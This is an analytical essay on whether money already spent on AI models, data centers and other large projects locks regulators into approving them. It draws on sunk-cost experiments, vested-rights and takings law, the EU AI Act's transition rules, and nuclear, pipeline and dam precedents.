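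Alliances mattered in mining too. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, Kennecott, an American company with allies inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Both companies had sunk large sums in Chilean mines, so sunk cost alone cannot explain the difference.

Compensation protects investors against hold-up, but it can encourage them to build in order to win approval. If a government had to repay the full cost of every project it refused, the developer in the example would build at any level of harm, because it would either earn 6 or get its 4 back. Aisbett, Karp and McAusland (2008), in *Police-powers, regulatory takings and the efficient compensation of domestic and foreign investors*, design compensation schemes intended to make both regulation and investment efficient. Under these schemes,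 a government is not limited to paying investors in full or paying them nothing.

### Sunk costs as a mistake

The regulator in the algebra ignores past spending, so she does not commit the sunk cost fallacy. A regulator who did would add the unrecovered money, which is 2 in the example, to the cost of refusal. She would then approve any project with a harm below 10 instead of 8, including the project at 9. She would thus lose the credible threat of refusal that a rational regulator keeps for grave risks, and with it her power to impose conditions.

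Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran the best-known tests of the sunk-cost fallacy. In one, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University theater were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. The researchers excluded six who had bought as couples and counted the tickets that the other 54 used. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the three groups did not differ significantly.

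This is a real decision with real money, but the evidence is weak. The first-half differences are statistically significant only on one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in just the predicted direction. A $7 discount also had almost the same effect as a $2 discount, although it reduced the sunk cost far more.

The questionnaires gave much larger effects. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the remaining money. When the researchers described the same poor prospects to 60 other students but said the airline had spent nothing so far, only 10 wanted to spend $1 million on the plane.

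That comparison allows a sensible explanation, because students may have doubted that $1 million could produce a good plane from scratch, whereas a nearly complete project plausibly needed only a little more. Arkes and Blumer checked this by raising the new plane's budget to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But the new project then cost ten times as much to complete as the old one. Neither version holds constant both the plane's quality and the money still to be spent, so neither fully separates the fallacy from the forward-looking reasoning in the algebra. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that their more complicated stories may allow other explanations, and they rely on the consistent pattern across all of them.

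Two other results are more relevant to regulators. When the researchers described the airline in the third person, so that students were judging someone else's project, 37 of 58 still favored finishing the plane, a smaller share than among those who imagined running the company themselves. In another version, students who imagined having already spent the money put the finished plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among the others. A regulator with the same tendency might overestimate the benefits of a finished AI model without mentioning its cost.

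Training in economics did not help. About a third of the students in an economics class chose a more expensive ski trip over one they expected to enjoy more. About a third of the psychology students did the same, whether or not they had taken economics.

Arkes and Blumer proposed that the desire to avoid waste causes the sunk cost effect, and Arkes later studied that desire in a 1996 paper. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered report whose study plan was reviewed before the results were known, reproduced two of the three studies it tested from that paper. In one of those two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

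No regulator took part in any of these experiments. *Wronging past rights* applies the bias to governments, citing a US interrogation program that cost well over $300 million and continued for about a decade, although reports within three months had suggested that its methods were ineffective. But the program also had many political motives behind it, so this one case cannot show how much past spending kept it going.

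Politicians appeal to sunk costs in public. Arkes and Blumer quote a senator who defended the unfinished Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway in 1981 by arguing that stopping would waste "funds already invested". They also quote a nuclear executive who wanted more plants under construction before opponents noticed, after which "no one in their right mind will stop us". The executive's reasoning can be sound, although Arkes and Blumer treat it as irrational. A half-built plant costs less to finish than a new one costs to build, so refusing it can be the worse choice even for someone who ignores past spending.

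### Changing the assumptions

The algebra gives the developer's money full weight. Suppose instead that the regulator counts each dollar the developer earns or spends as w dollars, and everyone else's dollars in full. Others receive a benefit of B − R, or 4, so after construction she approves if 4 + 6w − H exceeds 2w. If the harm is 7, w must be greater than 0.75. A regulator who counts the developer's dollar as 70 cents therefore still refuses the finished project.

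A regulator who gives no weight to the developer's interests (w = 0) approves only when the harm is below 4, whether or not the project has been built. At a harm of 7, the developer will accept conditions costing up to 4 once it has built the project, whereas a regulator with equal weights could get nothing. By contrast, a government that favors the developer, with w above 1.25, approves the finished project even at a harm of 9. Confining officials to questions of safety would therefore weaken lock-in even if they still decided after construction.

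Repeated dealings can make a regulator's threat of refusal credible when it would not be in a single case. Refusing a finished project with a harm of 7 leaves the public 1 worse off than approving it. If the refusal persuades another developer not to build a similar project, the public is 1 better off, so deterring one later project offsets the loss and deterring several produces a net gain. There are few frontier developers, and each would notice how a government treated the others. But the officials who face the complaints about a refusal may have left office before its benefits arrive.

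Investors can also bargain with the prospect of future investment. Thomas and Worrall show that if a host country and a company dealt with each other only once, the country would seize the investment, so the company would never make it. If the two expect to keep dealing, the company can threaten to stop investing. The best arrangement starts with low investment and raises it as the country's share of the returns grows, so that the country always has more to lose than to gain by breaking the agreement. A government that hopes for another data center is under similar pressure to be lenient about the last one. Repeated dealing helps whichever side has more to offer later, which may well be the developer when governments compete to host AI companies.

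Competition among developers can make a regulator more or less willing to refuse a project, depending on how dangerous the rival products are. If she refuses the finished project and customers turn to a safe rival that supplies 3 of the 10 in benefits, refusal yields 5, including the salvage value. She would then refuse a project with a harm of 7, because approving it yields only 3. If the rival also causes a harm of 5, refusal yields zero, and she approves the project even when its harm is 9. A regulator facing several developers with equally dangerous models may therefore have little reason to refuse any one of them, though she might have good reason to restrict them all.

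Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside, but it matters a great deal for AI because a regulator learns much of what she knows about a model by testing it after the training run. Suppose a model costs 4 to build and would bring benefits of 10, with a two-in-three chance of causing harm of 4 and a one-in-three chance of causing harm of 13. The average harm is 7, which leaves an expected net benefit of 3, so a regulator who had to make a final decision before construction would refuse. If she can wait for reliable tests, she will approve the model in the mild case, for a net benefit of 6, and refuse it in the grave case, leaving the salvage value of 2. The project is then worth about 0.7 more than it costs on average, so letting the developer build first is the right policy.

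This depends on tests that can distinguish the two cases. If the tests leave the estimate at 7, it falls in the moderate band, where the regulator approves a finished project. A developer with a dangerous model therefore gains from ambiguous evidence, and a rule requiring the developer to prove its model safe would matter more after construction than before it.

The algebra also lets the developer reject a condition and leave the regulator to choose between approval and refusal. Suppose instead that the law forbids use of the model until the regulator agrees. She can then offer a permit with a condition costing 3 and wait. The developer would keep 3 by accepting and 2 by abandoning the project, so its threat to walk away is not credible either. At a harm of 7, the outcome would depend on whether waiting hurt the developer more, as it paid interest and its lead shrank, or the public, as it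 went without the model's benefits. American officials can't do this, because a developer can release a model without a permit.

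## Does the law give a developer a right to use what it has already built?

In the bargaining examples, the regulator was free to refuse. A court could remove that freedom by ruling that the developer has a right to use what it built, or make refusal expensive by ordering the government to pay for the loss. American law has a doctrine for each outcome. A vested right lets an owner finish or use a project under the rules in force when the owner relied on them. The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property but requires it to pay "just compensation". Judges developed both doctrines mainly in disputes over land, and both protect an owner who relied on official permission far more than one who only spent money.

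### When an owner may finish under the old rules

A town can ordinarily change its zoning to forbid apartments on a site the day after someone buys it to build them. In most states, the owner is exempt from the new rule only if they hold a valid permit and have spent or committed substantial sums in good-faith reliance on it. The law firm Vorys distinguishes states where developers gain the right to build under the existing rules once they have a complete application or a permit from states that require both approval and substantial reliance. In the second group, data center developers are exposed to rule changes because they pay for land, engineering and utility work long before they put up a building.

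Estoppel, a closely related rule, bars a government from enforcing a law against someone its conduct misled. A vested-rights claim usually rests on a permit, but an estoppel claim can rest on other official acts or assurances. The two overlap so much that California's courts treat the vested-rights rule as a form of estoppel.

California also applies the majority rule strictly. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), Avco had subdivided and graded a tract in Orange County with the county's approval and was installing storm drains, streets and utilities. It had spent more than $2 million and owed another $740,000 when a new law required a permit from a coastal commission. The state supreme court held that Avco had no vested right to put up the buildings because it did not yet have building permits. By approving the preliminary work, the county had not promised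 that the rules would stay the same until Avco applied to build. California's legislature later softened the result by letting developers sign agreements with local governments that fix the rules in advance.

Other states protect owners much earlier. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), Washington's supreme court protected owners from the date they applied for a building permit. It wanted a fixed date so that judges would not have to sift through each side's maneuvers to find when spending became substantial. North Carolina's "permit choice" statute lets an applicant choose between the old and new rules if they change while the application is pending. One purpose of the statute, according to a version of the text in Zoneomics, a database of zoning codes, is to "secure the reasonable expectations of landowners".

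Where spending does count, its timing matters as much as its size. North Carolina's supreme court held in *Town of Hillsborough v. Smith* (1969) that an owner who knows a prohibition is imminent and hurries to spend money "in a race with the town commissioners" does not act in good faith. Otherwise any owner could defeat a new rule by starting construction as soon as the town announced a hearing. For one kind of claim, the code in Moore County's *Vested Rights*, also from North Carolina, requires an applicant to have spent or committed at least 25% of the project's cost, excluding land, in good faith and after receiving any permit the project needed. A permit that officials issued by mistake gives no protection.

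Lawyers nonetheless have good reason to tell clients to move early. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a WilmerHale briefing for data center companies, advises them to obtain key permits and document what they spend in reliance on those permits. Such advice also gives developers a motive to build before opposition forms. A rule that fixes rights at application removes that motive, though developers may then rush to file applications instead.

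### Data centers and new local rules

Local governments and voters repeatedly tested these doctrines in 2025 and 2026. On November 3, 2026, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). Some developers already had approvals for projects that the new rules would forbid.

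Ohio's supreme court gave the clearest ruling on October 20, 2026, when it unanimously held that the village of Lordstown need not process Bristolville 25 Developer's plan for four data centers. Bristolville had bought land there in February 2025 and submitted a draft site plan that October. An official told the company the next day that a ban was pending, and the council adopted it two weeks later. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) explains that under *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), an Ohio owner gains the right to a permit on filing the application. Bristolville had no such right because it had filed only the first document in a four-step review that comes before a permit application.

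A second Ohio dispute involves a company that had the approvals Bristolville lacked. In December 2025, the city of Trenton issued a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt data center by the real estate company Prologis, and further permits followed. About 80% of voters then approved a limit of 25 megawatts. Prologis sued on November 12, 2026, saying that it had spent more than $42 million on a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project". Giella reports that the city will defend the suit, while residents want the city to revoke the certificate.

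Prologis has a strong argument if Ohio's rule depends on the application or the certificate. If the court looks at spending instead, it may ask when the company learned of the proposed limit. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Case Announcements* (2026) include an order of August 19 allowing Trenton Data Center Campus, the project company, to join the residents' lawsuit over the ballot. The company therefore knew about the limit by then, and money it committed afterwards would be easier to attack as part of a race to spend before the limit took effect.

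In North Carolina, the developer Eco TIP had spent $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site when Chatham County adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026. The previous October, county officials had issued a zoning permit confirming that the site could hold a data center. A state judge exempted the project from the moratorium (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). Eco TIP's complaint (2026) had raised several grounds, including vested rights under statute and common law and a challenge to the moratorium itself.

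The $11 million alone would not have met a test like Moore County's. It would be a quarter of the project's cost only if the total were $44 million, and a 750-megawatt data center costs far more than that. The zoning permit was probably a much better basis for the claim than the spending.

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a lawsuit by judging a data center under the rules in force when its developers applied. The city had since changed its ordinance, but its planning commission approved the project 5–0 under the old one. The right to be judged by the old rules did not exempt the project from ordinary permit conditions, which the commission attached. One of the developers said they would try to meet many of the new requirements anyway.

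Several developers won without any ruling that their spending gave them a right. After Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium in 2026, RCM Hill, which had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, sued in federal court, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. The company sought $100 million and argued that the county had exceeded its powers, since Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. According to WilmerHale, the commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the company dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed after the county attorney warned of possible lawsuits, Laissle (2026) reports in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*.

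These retreats support a version of the lock-in claim, since a developer with more money at stake can claim larger damages and pay for a longer lawsuit. But they depend heavily on the size of the government's budget. A $100 million claim could overwhelm a rural county, while the federal government could pay it easily.

Other courts decided against local officials because of defects in the rules. In California, a judge struck down Imperial County's emergency moratorium because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The developer still had to complete an environmental review, and the county began drafting a new moratorium. In Texas, by contrast, a judge rejected developers' argument that two campuses deserved automatic approval because Hood County had missed a 30-day deadline.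 The court did not accept that the projects met the statute's definition of a development plan, according to the public radio station KTTZ (2026).

Having already started to build does not protect a developer whose original approval was defective. In November 2026 a Virginia judge halted construction of a Google data center and ordered a public hearing after a resident sued over open-meetings and open-records law (Dickens 2026, *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing*).

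### Applying vested rights to a model

A developer with a finished AI model is in a weaker position than Avco, which had official approval to grade its land. No agency approved the training run, and the local permits cover only the building. If Congress passed a licensing law next year, the developer would have no earlier permit to release its model on which to base a claim.

The developer's best reply is that it did everything the law required, because nobody needed a permit. Under zoning law, most states let an owner continue a lawful existing use after a town forbids it, such as running a shop on a street rezoned for houses. A model already serving customers resembles the shop. A trained but unreleased model looks more like a building under construction, and one still in training looks more like Avco's graded land.

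The government could argue that existing land uses lack protection when they endanger the public, and that many towns can close existing uses after a grace period. It could add that zoning protects a particular building on its site, while a model can spread to millions of users after the law changes. Courts might let current customers keep using a model while the developer applies for a license to expand access.

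Estoppel would help the developer even less, because the claim would be against the federal government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments after following a federal employee's mistaken advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court refused to order payment and observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. An official's favorable remark after a voluntary test would therefore give a developer little to rely on. The June 2026 executive order, which disclaims any mandatory license for frontier models, would also give little assurance, because a president can revoke an order and cannot use one to stop Congress from legislating.

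A formal license would strengthen the developer's legal position. If a statute let officials approve a model and did not address later changes, a company that spent billions deploying the model could argue that it had a vested right to keep using it. Congress could prevent most such claims by writing into every license that officials may amend or revoke it when evidence of danger appears, because the developer would then have relied on a permission it knew was conditional.

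### What the government might have to pay

A takings claim requires an identifiable property interest, and can fail at once without one. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's case partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting. An AI company would probably meet this requirement, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and weights that a company keeps secret plausibly qualify as trade secrets.

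The next question is whether the government has physically taken the property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Court treated this as a taking even though raisins are personal property rather than land. An order to give the government a model's weights for its own use would resemble the raisin program, but a refusal to allow release would not, because the company would keep the weights.

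An owner who keeps the property can still argue that a rule has destroyed its value. The oldest important case on this question, *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), strongly favors the government. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal, and the state adopted prohibition a few years later. The brewery had been worth $10,000 and was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that a state owes no compensation when it validly forbids a use of property that injures public health, morals or safety. Kansas had allowed breweries when Mugler built his, but the Court found that the state "did not thereby give any assurance" that the law would remain unchanged.

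Mugler's position was close to that of a developer that trains a model when no license is required and then faces a new law against releasing it. He too had sunk his money in a specialized asset, and the Court recognized the loss but did not treat it as a reason to restrain the state. The Court applied the same principle in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), when it upheld Los Angeles's closure of a brickyard that had been operating before houses surrounded it. The land's value fell from about $800,000 to $60,000.

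The developer could answer that the Court has narrowed the principle since then. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), it held that a regulation becomes a taking if it goes "too far". In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a state law barred him from building on them. The Court held that a state that removes all economic value from land must pay the owner, unless the owner never had a right to that use under existing property or nuisance law. The state could not avoid paying simply because its legislature had declared the use harmful. The developer could likewise argue that the dangers of its model are speculative, whereas everyone in Kansas could see the harm alcohol did.

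*Lucas* is less helpful to an owner of chips or weights because the Court distinguished land from personal property, whose owner should expect that a new regulation of commerce might make it worthless. The Court had already applied this idea in *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) to a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including those that traders had acquired legally. The traders could still own and exhibit the feathers, so losing their most profitable use was not a taking. A company that may keep a model but not sell it is in much the same position.

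Courts decide most remaining takings cases by weighing three factors from *Penn Central Transportation v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact of the government's action, its interference with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and its character. The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower above it, and the city's landmarks commission refused. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the owners could keep running the terminal as before and could transfer some of their building rights to other sites.

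The first factor depends on what the court compares the loss with. In the one-gigawatt example, refusing a single model cost the developer 2–12% of its outlay, and the highest estimate for a threshold rule was 64%, which is still below the losses in *Mugler* and *Hadacheck*. A developer would ask the court to consider only the weights, which could lose nearly all their value. *Penn Central* weakens that argument, because the Court considered the parcel as a whole and refused to treat the air above the terminal as separate property. But that rule concerned land, and a company that rented its computers and owned almost nothing except one model would have a better argument than a company with a large data center.

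*Monsanto* is the leading guide to the second factor. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health and safety data for its pesticides, and it had to submit data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register them. The agency could use some of this information to evaluate competitors' products and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court divided the dispute by date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told it | Result |
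|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An express guarantee for trade secrets | A taking, if an arbitration process did not fully compensate |
| After September 1978 | Use and disclosure allowed under stated terms | No taking |

Monsanto spent money on data in every period, but only an express promise gave it a protected expectation. Federal law makes no such promise to AI developers, so a model trained now would be treated much like data from the first period. The Court added that a company in an industry of long-standing public concern should have foreseen that the government might disclose its data. AI companies could hardly claim surprise, since some of their own leaders have called for regulation. A model trained after a licensing law took effect would resemble data from the third period, because the developer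 would have known the terms.

The developer's best argument is that an AI company needs no federal registration to release a model. Monsanto chose to seek a registration that it needed to sell pesticides, and the Court treated the disclosure of data as part of that exchange. In *Horne*, by contrast, the Court denied that selling raisins was a special benefit for which the government could demand property. A developer could therefore argue that releasing software is an ordinary business activity, and that it reasonably expected general rules about conduct rather than a ban on a finished product. This argument would be strongest if officials had encouraged the investment, for example by offering federal land and fast permits for the data center.

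The character of the government's action probably depends on how officials frame the refusal. A general rule that bans every model above a measured level of danger looks like the Kansas liquor law. An order against one company while a rival sells an equally dangerous model looks more like singling out an owner to bear a public burden. The general rule would cost the industry far more but would be easier to defend on this point.

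A temporary refusal is even easier to defend against a takings claim. The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A six-month hold on a model would be much shorter, although models lose value much faster than land.

Together, these cases make it unlikely that a developer would win compensation for a refusal based on good evidence of danger. If it did win, the award could be large, because courts normally measure compensation by the market value of what the government took. For a successful model, that could be many times the $5 billion spent on training and experiments in the example. The risk of such an award might make a cautious official hesitate, especially if the money came from her agency's budget.

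Even then, a takings claim would not give the developer permission to release the model. *Monsanto* confirmed that a court will not ordinarily block a taking for a public use when the owner can sue for payment afterwards. To release the model, the developer would have to show that the refusal was unlawful, perhaps because no statute authorized it or because the agency lacked evidence. Similar arguments succeeded against Imperial County's moratorium and pushed Hill County to repeal its own, and a developer that had spent very little could make them equally well.

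### When legislatures protect what exists

Legislatures often give owners more protection than a court would. Grandfathering exempts existing projects or products from a new rule, permanently or for a fixed time. Lawmakers may do this because they think a sudden change is unfair, want to avoid lawsuits, or face pressure from existing owners, who have organized while future owners have not. They can also pay owners to accept a closure as a political bargain, which the constitution does not require.

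Local data center rules commonly exempt existing or approved projects. Charlotte's 150-day moratorium does not cover projects that the city had already approved, as Fahey (2026) explains in *Data center pause highlights growth debate*. Lordstown's original ban spared data centers that were operating or under construction. Exempting the oldest projects probably made the rules easier to pass, and the governments kept the power to stop the rest.

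The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, takes the same approach. Article 111 treats existing products differently depending on their type. On August 2, 2025, new duties on documentation and copyright began to apply to providers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks. A company that put a model on the EU market before that date has until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance.

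This delay lasts only two years, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 make one lasting concession to sunk cost. Providers of these older models need not retrain them, or make them unlearn data, where this cannot be done for past actions or would impose a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any resulting gap in compliance, and the Commission's documentation requirements still apply.

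Article 111 is more lenient toward "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Systems already on the market at the cutoff date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their designs later change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the cutoff from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. This gave companies at least 16 more months to launch systems that may never have to follow the rules. The amendments also gave providers of existing systems that generate images, audio, video or text until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

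The Act's prohibitions, including bans on certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, apply to old and new systems alike. European lawmakers thus kept the power to refuse uses they considered intolerable, and gave existing products relief mainly from conditions. American courts draw the same distinction in *Mugler*, where prior investment was no defense against a ban on a harmful use.

Exemptions tied to a date can keep old products in use longer. The Clean Air Act of 1970 put its strictest federal standards on new and modified power plants, which gave owners a reason to keep old coal plants running and avoid changes that might count as modifications. An AI company could similarly leave a high-risk system's design alone to preserve its exemption, even if a redesign would make it safer. This incentive is weaker for frontier models because developers replace them within months and their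 exemption expires in 2027.

The EU's cutoff depends on when a model reached the market, regardless of when its developer paid for it. A company that had finished training a frontier model in July 2025 but released it that September got no extra time, however much it had spent. A law that used the start of training instead would protect more sunk investment, but would also reward developers for starting large training runs just before the deadline.

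## What happened to reactors, dams and pipelines built before final approval?

In August 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, let the Power Reactor Development Company start building one on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a relatively new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commission's safety advisers had been noncommittal at best about whether it could run safely. The permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to operate it. Three labor unions objected, arguing that the commission had to settle the safety question before allowing construction.

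The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the unions by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority let the Atomic Energy Commission issue a construction permit on a tentative finding of reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at this site. The definitive finding could wait until the company had finished the design and built the plant. The majority reasoned that reactors were changing fast and that engineers might solve some problems during construction.

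The unions also feared that the commission would find an enormous investment impossible to ignore when it decided. The majority replied that the law forbade the commission to take the investment into account, and the company conceded that it was "absolutely denied any authority to consider this investment". The company was building at its own risk and might lose everything. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress about this risk in 1954 but failed to get the law changed then or the following year.

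Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, did not think a legal prohibition would be enough. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because people want to salvage an investment and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" An agency that let construction begin would look foolish if it then refused to let the plant run. This fear would be weaker for AI, because no American agency approves training runs, so refusing a model would not mean admitting an earlier mistake.

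The commission did license the reactor, starting at low power in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted. The company repaired the reactor and restarted it in 1970, but in 1972 the commission declined to extend its license.

### Two licenses, then one

Under the two-step system, a utility applied for a construction permit, built the plant and then applied for an operating license. By the mid-1970s the commission had to hold a public hearing before issuing a construction permit, but it held one on the operating license only if someone with a stake asked. The public was therefore guaranteed a hearing only before the utility had spent most of the money, and the decisive safety finding came afterwards.

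The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, seems never to have made a final refusal of a finished commercial reactor on safety grounds. It came closest in January 1984, when one of its licensing boards denied an operating license to the Byron plant in Illinois because the board did not trust the utility's checks on its contractors. An appeal board ordered more hearings that May, and the licensing board approved the plant in October.

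The NRC could stop a plant without formally refusing it, so a list of refusals would leave out cases like the Zimmer reactor in Ohio. In November 1982 the NRC halted safety-related construction there because of poor workmanship and missing records. The owners considered the plant 97% complete and had spent about $1.7 billion, but fixing the problems might have doubled the cost. They gave up on the reactor in January 1984 and converted the plant to burn coal, which saved part of the investment.

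The NRC also made heavy use of its power to impose conditions. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it ordered dozens of changes at plants that were already running or under construction. Utilities paid for them because the alternative was an idle plant, as the hold-up claim predicts. The industry later won some protection through a 1985 rule on "backfits", meaning new requirements for existing plants, which required the NRC to show that a change would make a plant substantially safer and justify its cost. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987 because it could have let the NRC consider cost when setting the minimum level of safety. The NRC's 1988 version applies these tests only to changes that go beyond that minimum.

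Utilities disliked spending billions before they knew whether they could operate their plants, and from the late 1970s they and the government sought to shorten the process. *Innovation & Atomic Energy*, a law journal article from that period, noted that people might consider such proposals a threat to safety. In 1989 the NRC created the combined license, which Congress wrote into law in 1992. The NRC now approves the design, the site and eventual operation before major construction, and lists the tests that the finished plant must pass. It checks the results before the utility loads fuel. Opponents can get another hearing only by making an initial showing that the plant fails a listed test and that operating it would be unsafe.

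A combined license reduces the momentum Douglas described because regulators decide before the company spends the money. But it works only if engineers can specify in advance what makes a plant safe. Developers cannot yet do that for a frontier model, because they discover its abilities partly by testing it after training. A single early license for a model would therefore either rest on guesses or have to let officials refuse later, which would bring back the second step.

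In 2012 the NRC issued the first combined licenses, for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. After that, the regulator was no longer the main threat to the project. The owners had expected it to cost about $14 billion, according to Utility Dive, but design problems caused delays and overruns, and in 2018 two of the smaller owners had enough votes to stop it. The US Department of Energy, which had guaranteed loans for the reactors, warned the owners that it would enforce its rights under the loan agreements if they canceled. A government agency with its own money at stake was pressing for completion. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of two reactors of the same design abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

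### Refusals that held

The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham reactor, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, in 1984. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required an emergency plan for the surrounding area before a reactor could run at full power. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that it could not evacuate people in time, and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, backed the county. By the end of the dispute, the reactor's cost had grown from less than $100 million to roughly $5.5 billion.

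Like the regulator in Douglas's dissent, the NRC found a way to approve Shoreham. In 1987 it changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own emergency plan if local governments would not take part, and in April 1989 it gave the plant a full-power license. By then the utility had agreed to give the plant up. A state authority bought it for $1 and dismantled it, and the utility received rate increases that passed most of the cost to its customers. New York had no power to license reactors, but it controlled the utility's electricity rates, so it could offer the company rate increases in return for giving up the plant.

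Part of the emergency zone for the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire lay in Massachusetts, whose governor also refused to join in the planning. The NRC applied the same new rule and licensed Seabrook in 1990, and it still runs. Seabrook and Shoreham were both finished and had each cost billions. The clearest difference is that New Hampshire's government wanted its reactor and New York's did not.

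Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf in the 1970s at a cost of about 5 billion schillings, or roughly $350 million at the time. In a November 1978 referendum, voters rejected switching it on by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and parliament banned nuclear power the next month. The owners later sold parts to German plants of the same design and used the building to train operators. The power lines went to a nearby coal plant.

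The Keystone XL oil pipeline needed a presidential permit because it would cross the border from Canada. President Obama refused one in 2015, President Trump granted one, and President Biden revoked it on his first day in office in January 2021. Biden had promised this months earlier, while the developer, TC Energy, was building with money from the government of Alberta. About 8% of the pipeline was in place. TC Energy canceled the project that June and wrote off C$2.2 billion after tax. Alberta lost about C$1.3 billion.

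TC Energy then demanded more than $15 billion from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The agreement had expired in July 2020, but its replacement let investors bring certain older claims for three more years. In July 2024 a majority of the arbitrators dismissed the case because Biden had acted after NAFTA ended. They did not decide whether he had treated the company unfairly, so the ruling gives later investors little guidance on that question.

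Nord Stream 2, a pair of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany, cost about €9.5 billion. American sanctions stopped work in December 2019, when the pipelines were about 94% complete, but Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, finished them in September 2021. Germany's network regulator suspended certification that November because the operator was not a company under German law, a problem Gazprom could fix. Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted certification on February 22, 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the pipelines have never been certified. Explosions wrecked one of the two lines in September 2022.

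### Projects that prevailed

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, had almost finished the Tellico Dam when opponents argued that its reservoir would wipe out the snail darter, a three-inch fish protected by the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The trial judge refused to stop the project, noting that $53 million would be lost and that construction had begun years before the act, as Open Casebook recounts. An appeals court reversed him. By then the dam itself was complete, and TVA had obligated about $103 million and needed only $13–19 million more, according to GAO's *Costs, Alternatives, and Benefits of the Tellico Water Resources Project* (1977), a report by Congress's auditors.

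In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act barred completion of the Tellico Dam because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish. Congress had foreseen that the act would sometimes force agencies to change projects already under way, and none of its few hardship exemptions covered Tellico. The justices declined to make "fine utilitarian calculations" that weighed a dam costing more than $100 million against a species, according to a summary by the research database EBSCO. The money already spent had persuaded the trial judge, but the Supreme Court read the statute as leaving no room for that consideration.

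Congress responded by creating a cabinet-level committee that could grant exemptions. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico. Its members ignored the money already spent and compared the reservoir's benefits with the remaining costs, including the loss of the farmland it would flood. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, said that even at 95% complete the project "doesn't pay". Because the land was so valuable for another use, refusing the exemption made sense on future costs and benefits alone.

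Supporters in Congress then attached an exemption to a spending bill. President Carter signed it in September 1979, and TVA filled the reservoir that November. Congress had overruled both a court and an expert committee, even though the committee thought the project would lose money from that point on. Neither the formal model's salvage value nor the wish to avoid waste fully explains the vote, since local jobs and the standing of the project's sponsors were also at stake.

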